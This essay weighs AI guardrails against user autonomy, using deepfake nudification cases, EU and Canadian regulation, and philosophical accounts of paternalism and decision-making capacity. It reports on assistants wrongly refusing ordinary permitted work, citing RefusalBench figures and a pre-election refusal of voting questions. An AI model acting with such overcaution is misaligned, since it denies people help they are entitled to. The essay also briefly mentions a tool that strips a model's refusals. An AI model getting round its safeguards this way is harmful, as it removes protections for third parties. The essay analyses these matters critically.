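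The user is responsible, but other people can be too. A locksmith who opens a flat for a stranger without checking is at fault, even if the stranger promises to take responsibility for whatever happens inside. We excuse the knife-maker for different reasons. He doesn't know what any buyer plans to do, nearly all of them will use the knife to cook, and he isn't there when one of them misuses it. xAI's computers made each picture in response to a particular request, and many of those requests must have made it fairly clear what the user wanted.

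Hartford is more like the knife-maker, because he publishes a model and never sees the requests. The Canadian reasoning about hosting doesn't fit him well, although Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, thinks the finding shows that organisations may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse. Hartford also concedes that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous requests, which puts him closer to the regulator than to xAI.

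### When can the rules sit outside the tool?

Defenders of permissive design can reply that pens, cameras and search engines also serve whoever is using them, which is a better argument than claiming that only users are responsible. We don't want pens to monitor what people write in case it is criminal. Instead, we have laws against blackmail and voyeurism, and we enforce them against the people who commit those crimes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told NPR, in a story Michigan Public carried, that AI is an information system like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool.

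This division of labour has considerable advantages. A court can hear both sides, find out whether the woman agreed to the picture and make an exception for satire. A guardrail has only one photograph and a one-sentence request, so it may refuse a woman who wants a nude picture of herself. Voters can also change a law, which partly answers Weidmann's complaint that a few companies decide what is acceptable.

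For most requests that could hurt someone else, rules outside the assistant are enough. Suppose a shopkeeper uses an assistant to write a letter to the local newspaper falsely accusing a competitor of selling rotten meat. The competitor will hear about it, the editor knows who sent it, and a court can order a correction and damages. An assistant that questioned everyone who wanted to write an angry letter would do more harm than good.

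A stabbing victim knows about the attack and often saw who did it, but a woman may never learn that a stranger has made a fake nude from her photograph. If she does, she may find only an anonymous account in another country. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that EU rules were failing because they applied only after the harm, relied on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on large platforms when most of the harm was on small sites, often offshore. The researchers searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time, but these are public figures with staff and lawyers, which most victims don't have.

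The effect on deterrence is easy to see with some simple arithmetic. For someone who only weighs costs and benefits, the law's deterrent is roughly:

deterrent = chance of punishment × size of penalty

Suppose the penalty is as bad as losing £5,000. If one offender in ten is punished, the expected loss from offending is £500. If one in 10,000 is punished, it is 50p, and the penalty would have to rise to £5 million to deter as strongly, which hardly anyone could pay. The law can still punish the few people it catches, but it can't protect the woman in advance or easily put things right afterwards. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that images stayed available through direct links after the posts had gone.

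Regulators can act against the company instead, since it is easier to find than its users, but they are slow. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the British regulator opened its case on 12 January, and in October it was still gathering evidence and had not made a provisional finding. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies declined, and the Office is now calling for laws that provide for fines and the power to issue orders.

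One effect of the law, though, was to get a company to add a guardrail. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal.

Ordinary tools also have guardrails when the law alone would work badly. Many colour photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, although counterfeiting is already a crime. A forged note may pass through many hands before anyone notices, and few people have an honest reason to make a good copy of one. Altering a photograph to make a real person appear naked is similar, but it has more honest uses.

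### The EU's requirement for guardrails

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale, supply and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

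The ban that negotiators agreed in May covered both systems made for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Mill could have accepted the first part, because an app that exists to undress people without their consent is like a poison that people buy only for murder. The second part goes further than he did with poisons, since it applies to general image tools with many innocent uses. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives abuse detection as an example of an adequate safeguard. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, adds refusal training. A company that offers Europeans an image tool that never refuses is therefore probably breaking the law.

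Sites don't necessarily obey the rule. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up warning asking users to confirm that they had consent, which relies entirely on the user's honesty.

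The researchers tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. None rejected it on content grounds, and six produced a nude for free. Because the woman didn't exist, the test couldn't prove that the sites would have undressed a real person without consent, although a checkbox seems unlikely to have prevented it. The test was also run on the ban's first morning, so it is little evidence of how well the ban will work once authorities start to enforce it.

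### Uncensored models at home

The Canadian finding and most of the EU's enforcement depend on having a company to pursue. When someone runs an uncensored model on his own computer, there may be no company involved. Michigan Public's May 2026 story describes how easy this has become. Weidmann's program, Heretic, can remove a model's refusals in a few minutes after two lines of instructions, and the head of Alice, an AI security company, says a laptop costing about $400 is enough.

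The story has much less evidence of what people do next. Alice found a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted an AI model to help with scam calls, and another who recommended Heretic, but that doesn't show that a scam took place. The only evidence that the pro-ISIS chat room member researched explosives is his own claim, which reached NPR through a group that campaigns against extremism. The story doesn't identify anyone harmed with the help of an uncensored model. People have also used popular chatbots with guardrails to plan mass violence and make deepfake child abuse images, according to the story, so we can't assume that guardrails would have stopped those who misuse uncensored models.

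The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, however, because models that run in private would leave little evidence either way. This privacy benefits honest users, but it also means that nobody keeps a record like the poison seller's register. Police can still catch the scammer, because he has to phone somebody and move money through a bank. They have much less evidence to work with if a man makes a picture at home and posts it anonymously.

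Guardrails work badly here too, since he can remove them, though they may still stop people who wouldn't go to the trouble. Other options are to leave dangerous material out of the training data, have hosting sites restrict models made for harmful purposes, or pursue the businesses that put a model online. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the nudifier sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of such models.

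Weidmann objects that restrictions would leave only the powerful with unrestricted models. This is a good reason to worry about restricting general-purpose models, because governments and large companies will have their own versions whatever the rules are. But it is a much weaker reason to let everyone use AI to make nude images from photographs of other people. That would give more power to a man with a photograph of his colleague, and the colleague would be no better able to stop him.

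## Is refusing a request paternalistic?

Some refusals protect a third party, as when an assistant refuses to digitally undress a man's colleague, but many protect only the person asking. Suppose Ruth, who is 45, wants a plan for swimming alone across a cold mountain lake in April. The swim is legal and puts nobody else at risk, so under the harm principle nobody may stop her by force. If an assistant refuses to help her for her own safety, people who dislike guardrails will call the refusal paternalistic.

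### The case against guardrails

Ruth knows how well she copes with cold water, how often she has done this before and what the swim means to her, while the assistant's maker has only one sentence that she typed. The maker is unlikely to be able to judge better than Ruth whether the risk is worth taking, and she would have a complaint even if it could. Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not a better one exists. Philosophers who follow Kant say that overruling a competent adult for her own good treats her as a means to that good and ignores the ends she has chosen.

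The shop sells Ruth a wetsuit without asking whether she has thought it over, and the library lends her a book on cold-water swimming. An assistant that won't discuss the swim treats her more like a child who has asked to play by the river. It would also refuse a lifeguard or a woman who has swum the English Channel, because it can't tell them from a beginner.

The moral part of this argument is hard to reject, but whether it applies to refusals is less clear, because nobody has stopped Ruth from swimming.

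### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person by doing something, or by failing to do it, if this:

1. interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy;
2. happens without the person's consent;
3. happens only because the one acting believes it will improve the person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

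Ruth has not consented to a refusal. Dworkin's third condition is harder to meet because of the word "only", since companies rarely have a single reason for a rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists three goals: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm to users or others, and keeping the company's "license to operate". If OpenAI's model refused Ruth partly to protect her and partly to avoid lawsuits, the refusal would not meet the condition as worded. Dworkin himself wonders whether the condition is too strict.

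Dworkin considers interference the trickiest condition. In his example, a wife hides her sleeping pills from her husband, who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but the pills are hers, and Dworkin leaves it open whether she has limited his liberty. An assistant that withholds its swimming advice is in a similar position.

Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist intervenes only where a person may not be choosing knowingly and voluntarily, and lets her go ahead once it is clear that she is. A hard paternalist sometimes stops her even then. Another distinction is between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist corrects mistakes about means, for instance if Ruth wants to reach the far shore alive and wrongly thinks she can do it without a wetsuit. A strong paternalist also overrules her aims, and might decide that the thrill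 isn't worth the danger whatever she thinks.

Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most closely associated with soft paternalism, thought the state should leave adults' voluntary choices alone, however harmful to themselves. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* lists what Feinberg thought made a choice less than voluntary: coercion, ignorance of relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning, or too little thought. His rule was narrow, which matters when people quote him against AI companies. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) notes that Feinberg accepted governments taxing cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. As far as Arneson can tell, Feinberg took no position on whether private individuals may act for paternalistic reasons.

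### Mill's unsafe bridge

The standard example of soft paternalism comes from Mill's *On Liberty*. A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill then argues that if the bridge might hold, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

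Ruth's swim is like the risky bridge, since most people who swim across cold lakes survive. The official grabs the man because there is no time to warn him, but an assistant almost always has time to warn Ruth, and it only produces text rather than stopping anyone. Mill's example therefore gives very little support to refusing Ruth's request and quite a lot to warning her. It also doesn't support a permissive assistant that says nothing about danger, because Mill thought the man should be warned.

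Soft paternalism can also justify more intervention than it seems to. As Begon explains, a soft paternalist may step in just to check whether a choice is voluntary, or may ban an activity because people often take it up carelessly. An assistant that questioned everyone who mentioned a dangerous hobby would be following soft paternalism fairly closely, but it would be unbearable to use, and it would annoy people who like to act on impulse. Other critics complain that soft paternalism permits too little intervention, because it lets people do themselves any amount of harm once their choice counts as voluntary. Both complaints are about how much soft paternalism depends on whether a choice is fully voluntary, which is hard to judge even in person.

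### Is declining to help a kind of interference?

On Seana Shiffrin's account, paternalism doesn't require interference, so a maker can't show that declining to plan a swim isn't paternalistic just by saying that it doesn't interfere. *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* (Spector, 2006) quotes her definition, which covers both actions and omissions. A person is paternalistic when she substitutes her own judgement or agency for another's, in a matter that is properly the other's to control, because she thinks her own is superior. In Shiffrin's example, a friend won't help put up some shelves because he thinks it would do the other person good to learn carpentry. He uses no force, but he has taken over a decision that wasn't his. His refusal wouldn't be paternalistic if his reason were a bad back or simply not wanting to help.

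Shiffrin also defends some refusals to help. She says she could decline to buy cigarettes for a smoker without being paternalistic, because she thinks she should not contribute substantially to someone's addiction or illness. She isn't trying to make the smoker quit, and her reason would hold even if she knew that somebody else would buy him more cigarettes, or worse ones. She uses the same concern about one's own involvement to explain why a court might refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract that both sides signed freely. A judge can decline to lend the state's power to exploitation without thinking the victim was foolish.

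On Shiffrin's account, whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. It is paternalistic if the maker refuses because it thinks Ruth can't be trusted to judge the danger, but not if the maker refuses because it doesn't want to help plan something that may drown her.

Spector objects that both sides' free and informed consent to a contract normally removes the unfairness, so there is nothing immoral for the court to stay out of. His objection concerns contracts, but a similar one applies to Ruth. If she understands and accepts the risk, the maker can't be refusing to take part in a wrong against her. To justify refusing, it seems to need to hold that her death would be bad enough to override her agreement, which is close to the judgement it said it wasn't making. Shiffrin could reply that people may care about what they help to bring about without claiming authority over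 anyone. This seems right for a person with a conscience, but it is harder to say what it means for a company that sells a subscription, even though its employees have consciences.

Shiffrin's account also applies to permissive assistants. She thinks giving people more options can be paternalistic if they have said they would rather not have them. Miriam, the religious user, asked for an assistant that would refuse to give her sexual material in a weak moment. If a maker removed that guardrail because it believed people develop better characters when they have to resist temptation, it would be substituting its judgement for hers.

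### Does a refusal insult the user?

The philosopher Jonathan Quong gives a different account of why paternalism is wrong. On his definition, as Begon sets it out, one person acts paternalistically towards another by trying to improve the other's welfare, interests or values in some decision, out of a negative judgement about the other's ability to handle that decision well. The doubt may be about reasoning, willpower or control of emotions. Quong's example is refusing to lend a friend £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. The friend has no right to the money, but the refusal still treats him as someone who can't run his own life. Quong thinks this is presumptively wrong because it gives a competent adult an inferior status, as if they had temporarily lost the ability to pursue their own good.

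Lacking information is different from lacking ability. If Ruth has never heard that sudden cold can make a swimmer gasp and breathe in water, telling her implies nothing bad about her abilities, because nobody is born knowing it.

A maker could reply that it has made no judgement about Ruth, since it has one rule for everybody and doesn't know who she is. A rule aimed at thousands of strangers is indeed less personal than a friend's refusal. But if the maker adopted the rule because it thinks most people are bad at judging cold water, then it has judged Ruth along with the rest, and she may find that more insulting. The maker could also say that the judgement is true. People do sometimes reason badly about risk, and as Begon notes, it is hard to see why a true belief should be an insult. Some philosophers therefore say that the wrong lies in acting on doubts about someone's judgement when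 the decision is hers, not in having those doubts.

These are the results for three replies that Ruth might get:

| Reply | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to plan the swim | Probably not paternalistic, since she can still swim | Paternalistic if the maker thinks it knows better, but not if it only wants no part in the swim | Paternalistic if the maker doubts that she can weigh the risk |
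| It plans the swim and urges her not to go alone | Not paternalistic, since nothing stops her | Not paternalistic, since reasoning with her respects her judgement | Paternalistic if the maker doubts that she can weigh the risk |
| It plans the swim and mentions the gasp reflex | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic if she may simply not have known |

George Tsai would be stricter than Shiffrin about the warning. He argues that even honest, rational persuasion can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust and doesn't give the other person a chance to think for themselves first. This describes quite well why unrequested warnings annoy people. A paragraph of cautions above the swimming plan gives Ruth no chance to think of any of them herself, while one sentence about the gasp reflex still leaves her plenty to think about.

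The full answer with a relevant fact does at least as well as the other replies on all three accounts. Objections to paternalism are therefore good reasons to prefer it to a refusal, but they give a maker no reason to leave the fact out. Leaving it out to avoid seeming paternalistic misunderstands those objections. The worst reply would probably be a plan that looks complete but, for Ruth's own good, leaves out the most dangerous route. Dworkin counts withholding information a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, and Ruth would have no reason to look elsewhere, as she would after an open refusal.

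### When a few companies refuse alike

A maker's best defence has been that Ruth can get her plan somewhere else. A customer can go to another pharmacist if one won't sell him a legal medicine. But if three chains own every pharmacy in the country and none of them will sell it, he faces something very close to a ban, even though each chain has only declined to help. Weidmann's complaint that a few companies decide what is acceptable is strongest in this form, because refusal then counts as a kind of interference whatever the companies' motives.

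Wang and Göksel, in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, add several reasons to expect AI companies to refuse the same requests. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and governments can pressure all of them at once. American law mostly protects social networks from liability for what their users post. AI companies may not have that protection because they describe their models as producing new content, so refusing is the safe choice. New models also learn partly from text that older models wrote, which can carry old restrictions into new products. Wang and Göksel worry that an American who urgently needs help with abortion care could be refused because the government has pressured the company.

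They also give a real example from the months before the 2024 US presidential election, when OpenAI used its system prompt to tell ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures, including registration, early voting and mail-in ballots. Presumably OpenAI was afraid of wrong answers, which is a fair worry. But registering to vote is one of the least controversial things a citizen can ask about.

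Wang and Göksel define censorship as any intentional suppression of content by states or corporations, and they accept that it isn't always objectionable. Calling a refusal censorship in this sense therefore doesn't show that it is wrong, but it does draw attention to who is refusing. The complaint is about power, so it applies even when the company's motive isn't paternalistic. A company that refuses Ruth's request for legal safety closes off an option just as firmly as one that refuses for her own good.

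OpenAI seems to accept part of the charge of paternalism. It says it limits intellectual freedom only where it believes it has to, because it expects AI to become as basic to society as internet infrastructure.

The complaint is stronger if companies all refuse the same requests, but the best recent figures suggest that they often don't. People can also turn to uncensored models, which were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to a report cited by Michigan Public. That option helps people who know such models exist and can run one, but it doesn't help Ruth much if she has only a phone and has used the same chatbot for two years.

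### How often do assistants refuse wrongly?

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May on 141 requests for help with designing proteins. (Nous Research has an unrelated test of the same name.) The requests came in sets of three, with the same kind of task but different targets: an ordinary human protein, a target from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and a target from an organism or toxin in the highest risk group. The researchers gave each model each request five times, and other models sorted the replies.

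The models refused 30.2% of requests overall, but rates varied widely. Amazon Nova Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 refused fewer than 1%, while Kimi K2.6 refused about 95%. Only two-thirds of the requests involved dangerous targets, so even if Kimi refused all of those, it must also have refused about 85% of the harmless ones. Because some models rarely refuse, a biologist whom Kimi turns away can probably get help elsewhere, which weakens the pharmacy argument, at least in biology.

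A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a good sign. The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, and DeepSeek V3.2 refused only one of 75 attempts. To measure whether models refuse the right things, they used a simple score:

J = share of highest-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 1 if it refuses every highest-risk request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, though six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the highest-risk requests, so its extra refusals presumably blocked research that should have gone ahead. Grok's score is good evidence that a developer can reduce wrongful refusals without removing guardrails.

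These figures cover one field, and even the highest-risk requests had a legitimate research purpose, so people could disagree about which refusals were wrong. Weidener and colleagues also work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they had received outright refusals of routine tasks themselves. But they cite OR-Bench, an earlier and much larger test of 80,000 requests, in which models with more safety training also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

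Hardly any of these refusals are paternalistic. A company that won't help a biologist design a protein that binds to a toxin is worried about an epidemic or an attack, not the biologist's welfare. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models gave safety policy as the reason, which suggests a standard response rather than a judgement about the particular scientist. The biologist has every right to be annoyed, but the complaint is that the company has misjudged the danger to others.

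The harm from a mistaken refusal depends on who is asking. Scientists increasingly use a model to run a chain of programs, and one refusal in the middle stops the whole job. Weidener and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three of six leading models refused every task. For someone who has worked up the courage to ask about something private, the harm may go beyond lost time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, counts a reply that steers the user to another topic as a refusal, because the user still hasn't had an answer.

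The wording of a refusal matters too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, so they did not test harmless requests. The models complied at least partly with 21%. When they refused, most models usually said that the request was harmful, improper or illegal, rather than giving no reason, saying they were unable to help, or citing company policy. The researchers warn that this can leave people feeling ashamed or provoked. Dworkin's distinctions help here, because disapproving of what someone wants is different from doubting that she can look after herself. Many refusals that users call paternalistic are closer to moralising, which users are entitled to dislike even if it isn't paternalistic.

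### Could a guardrail ever be perfect?

Better engineering should reduce wrongful refusals, but it can't always eliminate them. Suppose a guard is any program that reads an output and either blocks it or lets it through, and a policy is the set of outputs the guard should block. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that for some policies, no guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one.

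The proof assumes that the model could produce any finite text. Under that assumption, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is "decidable", meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a given text is forbidden. A developer can use such an algorithm as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard would be such an algorithm, because checking whether it blocks a text would show whether the text is forbidden.

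A program can enforce a list of banned phrases by searching for them, but no program can always tell whether another program would delete a user's files. For any program P, we can write a new one that simulates P and then deletes the files if P finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so if we had a guard that identified harmful programs perfectly, we could use it to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. A guard that stops all the harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones, and one that passes all the harmless programs must let infinitely many harmful ones through.

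Guardrails can still work well despite this result. Real assistants have a limit on the length of their replies, and with such a limit a perfect guard exists in principle, though there is no general method for building it. The proof also sets no minimum for the average error rate, which could be tiny. A monitor that watches a program run and can halt it whenever it is about to delete a file can perfectly enforce a rule against deleting files.

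Ruth's request is difficult for a more ordinary reason. The same plan is fine for a strong swimmer and dangerous for a weak one, and more computing can't tell the assistant which she is, because that information isn't in the text. But Amer and colleagues' practical conclusion still applies to her: whoever sets a policy has to choose which mistakes to accept, and should say so openly. They also argue that blocking more isn't automatically safer, because a blocked reply may contain a warning that somebody needed. If the assistant refuses Ruth, she may go swimming anyway, without the warning it could have given her about the gasp reflex.

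### What the companies accept

OpenAI says that it values human autonomy and does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality" very broadly. Instead it has a few hard rules that users can't override, mostly about catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law, and a larger number of defaults that they can. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that this approach still involves moral judgements, since deciding what "helpful and safe" means is "inherently value-laden".

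In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and would break the rules if it first asked the user to justify the business ethically. Dworkin uses cigarette-makers to illustrate "impure" paternalism, which restricts one group in order to protect another group that has accepted the risk. OpenAI rejects this kind of paternalism in the tobacco example.

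OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided that the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or to others. It makes no exception there for users who understand the harm and accept it. Read literally, this permits hard paternalism where the harm is serious enough, but almost none about ideas. Altman's promise to treat adults like adults suggests a softer approach, with separate rules for teenagers. But OpenAI has shelved its adult mode, which would have allowed erotica. Investors were among those who objected, so that restriction is not simply paternalistic.

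In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Claude would probably give Ruth her plan, perhaps with a sentence about the cold. This position is mostly soft paternalism, but it leaves a little room for hard paternalism, because Claude could sometimes put a person's welfare ahead of their informed choice.

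xAI has sounded the least paternalistic of the three. When it introduced Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy" questions that most other AI systems reject. Taken alone, that aim leaves hardly any room for protecting adults from their own choices. The current terms of service are less relaxed, since they forbid harmful uses, and if "harmful" includes harm to the user, they allow some hard paternalism after all.

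Even Nous Research counts refusal as the right answer to requests about suicide and self-harm. If its reason is that people who make these requests are often unable to weigh what they are asking for, the refusal is soft paternalism. It is close to Mill's exception that a man may be forcibly stopped from crossing a dangerous bridge if he is delirious.

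## When does a stated wish settle what should be done?

Mill makes an exception for the delirious man but gives no test for deciding who is too confused to choose. Doctors need one, because a patient who refuses treatment may die. They ask whether she has decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to make this particular decision at this time. If she does, they must accept her refusal, however foolish they think it is. Otherwise someone else, usually a relative, decides for her.

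### A woman who refuses an amputation

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Her surgeons recommend amputating below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her own doctor, who has known her for 15 years, thinks she has become more confused over the past year and now seems depressed.

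In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), Appelbaum, who is a psychiatrist, and the psychologist Thomas Grisso listed four abilities that the law looks for. Her doctor could check them like this:

| Ability | What the doctor might ask | How she could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | Have you decided about the operation? | She refuses at breakfast, agrees at lunch and refuses again at supper |
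| Understanding | Can you tell me in your own words what the surgeons suggest, and why? | She can't say what the operation is for, however often he explains it |
| Appreciating | What do you think will happen if we don't operate? | She can repeat that the surgeons expect her to die, but doesn't believe it applies to her |
| Reasoning | How did you reach your decision? | She can't connect her refusal to anything she wants |

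Appreciation is the easiest of these to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a similar patient who could repeat everything her surgeons had told her about her gangrenous feet but kept talking about what she would do once they had healed.

The four questions test the woman's abilities, not whether refusing is a good idea. A diagnosis doesn't settle whether she has those abilities. According to Appelbaum, only 20 to 25% of patients admitted to hospital with depression are impaired in any of them, compared with about half of those admitted with acute schizophrenia. If the woman has all four abilities, she is competent to refuse, and her wish to die with her body intact is a reason like any other.

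Doctors are not very good at judging whether a patient can validly consent to treatment when they rely on their impressions. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients which estimated that as many as 48% could not. Their doctors and nurses had recognized this in only about a quarter of those patients. In another study, five doctors watched recordings of capacity interviews and agreed with one another hardly more than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When researchers gave doctors specific legal standards to apply, kappa rose to 0.46.

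### What the law presumes

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person in England and Wales is presumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision", or before taking "all practicable steps" to help him decide.

The word "merely" still allows a surprising choice to raise concern. If a cautious man suddenly gives his savings to someone he met last week, his family may have good reason to ask whether he is well, but the gift doesn't prove that he isn't.

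People tend to forget the duty to help. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest finding somewhere the person feels comfortable, or bringing in an expert who can help them express their views. Appelbaum adds medical steps, such as treating a fever or reducing sedation, and recommends a second assessment at a different time before anyone concludes that a patient lacks capacity.

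Help with decisions doesn't always work. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, compared 30 patients with 30 healthy people. The patients scored lower only on understanding, averaging 5.08 out of 6 against 5.50. Half of the patients also saw brain scans, a diagram and the medicine in its box, which made no significant difference. With about 15 patients in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The scores also suggest that most people with early Alzheimer's can still do much of what the law requires.

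### Should the standard rise with the risk?

Appelbaum would require the woman with the ulcer to perform relatively well on the four abilities, because her refusal may kill her. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock give the best-known defence of this approach in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They argue that we assess capacity because we care both about people running their own lives and about protecting them from harm. If we cared only about freedom, doctors would obey any wish a patient managed to express. Setting the standard therefore means balancing the two, and the right balance depends on how bad a mistake would be.

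Suppose a patient has an infection that will kill her unless she takes a safe course of antibiotics. She loses very little if she accepts the tablets without understanding much about them, but she dies if she refuses them with the same limited understanding. On Buchanan and Brock's view, she could be competent to accept the tablets and, at the same time, not competent to refuse them.

Critics find it bizarre that a person's competence should depend on what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same on the day when her place at chef school depends on the omelette. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, argue that the point of finding a patient competent to decide about a kind of treatment is to let her make whatever decision she wants about it.

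Another worry is the power this gives doctors. A doctor nearly always thinks refusing his recommendation is riskier than accepting it, so his patients face the harder test exactly when they disagree with him. How risky a choice is also depends on what the patient values. A Jehovah's Witness who believes a blood transfusion would cut her off from God does not think refusing one is the dangerous option.

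Some critics would keep the same standard for every choice but demand clearer evidence that the patient meets it when more is at stake. This seems better to me than saying that her abilities shrink as the danger grows, but it still means questioning dissenters harder than people who agree.

Culver and Gert don't want doctors to accept every refusal either. One of their examples is a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy because she is terrified of it, although it has helped her before. They think doctors should challenge her decision, and would judge it by what most reasonable people would think. That protects her, but it also subjects people with unusual values to majority opinion, which the capacity test was meant to prevent.

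### Whose wish is it?

A person can pass the capacity test and still leave observers doubting that the choice is really hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes interviews with ten young women with anorexia, who did about as well on a standard capacity test as healthy people. Most of them intended to keep losing weight, and they said that being thin mattered more to them than family, work or even life. Some philosophers think the test must be missing something, and theories of autonomy are attempts to identify it.

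In a less extreme case, Claire, an accountant, asks an assistant to write a letter resigning from her job so that she can look after her husband's parents. She has all four abilities.

Harry Frankfurt's theory is about the wants people have about their own wants. Claire wants to resign. If she also wants to be moved by that wish, because she is glad to be someone who puts family first, the decision is her own. If she is acting out of guilt she wishes she didn't feel, she is more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wanting not to want it. But wants about wants have causes too. If Claire's husband has spent ten years telling her that a good wife would be glad to give up work, he may have caused her gladness.

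John Christman therefore looks at the history of the wish. He holds, roughly, that Claire is autonomous if she would not feel alienated from her wish after undistorted reflection on how she came to have it. Someone who discovered that her husband had worn her down might well disown the wish, while someone who fondly remembered her own grandmother's care probably wouldn't.

*Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects accounts of autonomy that start from people's relationships. On some of these accounts, Claire's autonomy depends on whether she trusts her own judgement and believes her wishes count, since years of belittling can destroy both. On others, it depends on whether she could say no without losing her home. Stoljar also looks at the content of the norms behind a choice. If Claire is resigning because she has absorbed the idea that a woman's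 career matters less than a man's, Stoljar would doubt that the choice is autonomous, even if Claire endorses it calmly.

Claire types the same sentence in all of these cases. To find out more, an assistant would have to ask about her marriage, which most people who want a resignation letter would find outrageous. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that theories of autonomy tend to be too abstract to guide practice and too demanding, since they would disqualify many ordinary decisions. That is why doctors don't base their tests on these theories, and it is a good reason for an assistant not to apply them either.

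### Wanting less because less is available

Perhaps Claire says she never liked accountancy anyway. Jon Elster compared this change of heart to the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a wish that has shrunk to fit the available options. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue that governments should not judge poor people's lives only by how satisfied they say they are. If a woman who has always eaten last says she gets enough, her answer doesn't justify leaving her hungry.

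The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse. People apply it much more readily to poor women, disabled people and members of strict religions than to a lawyer who has come to believe he never wanted free evenings. Elizabeth Barnes objects that when disabled people say they are happy as they are, others dismiss this as adaptation because they have already assumed that disability is bad. Uma Narayan argues that women who follow restrictive customs are often bargaining sensibly within limits they didn't choose. Serene Khader treats a suspected adaptive preference as a reason to talk to the person about what she would want if she had better options, not a reason to decide for her.

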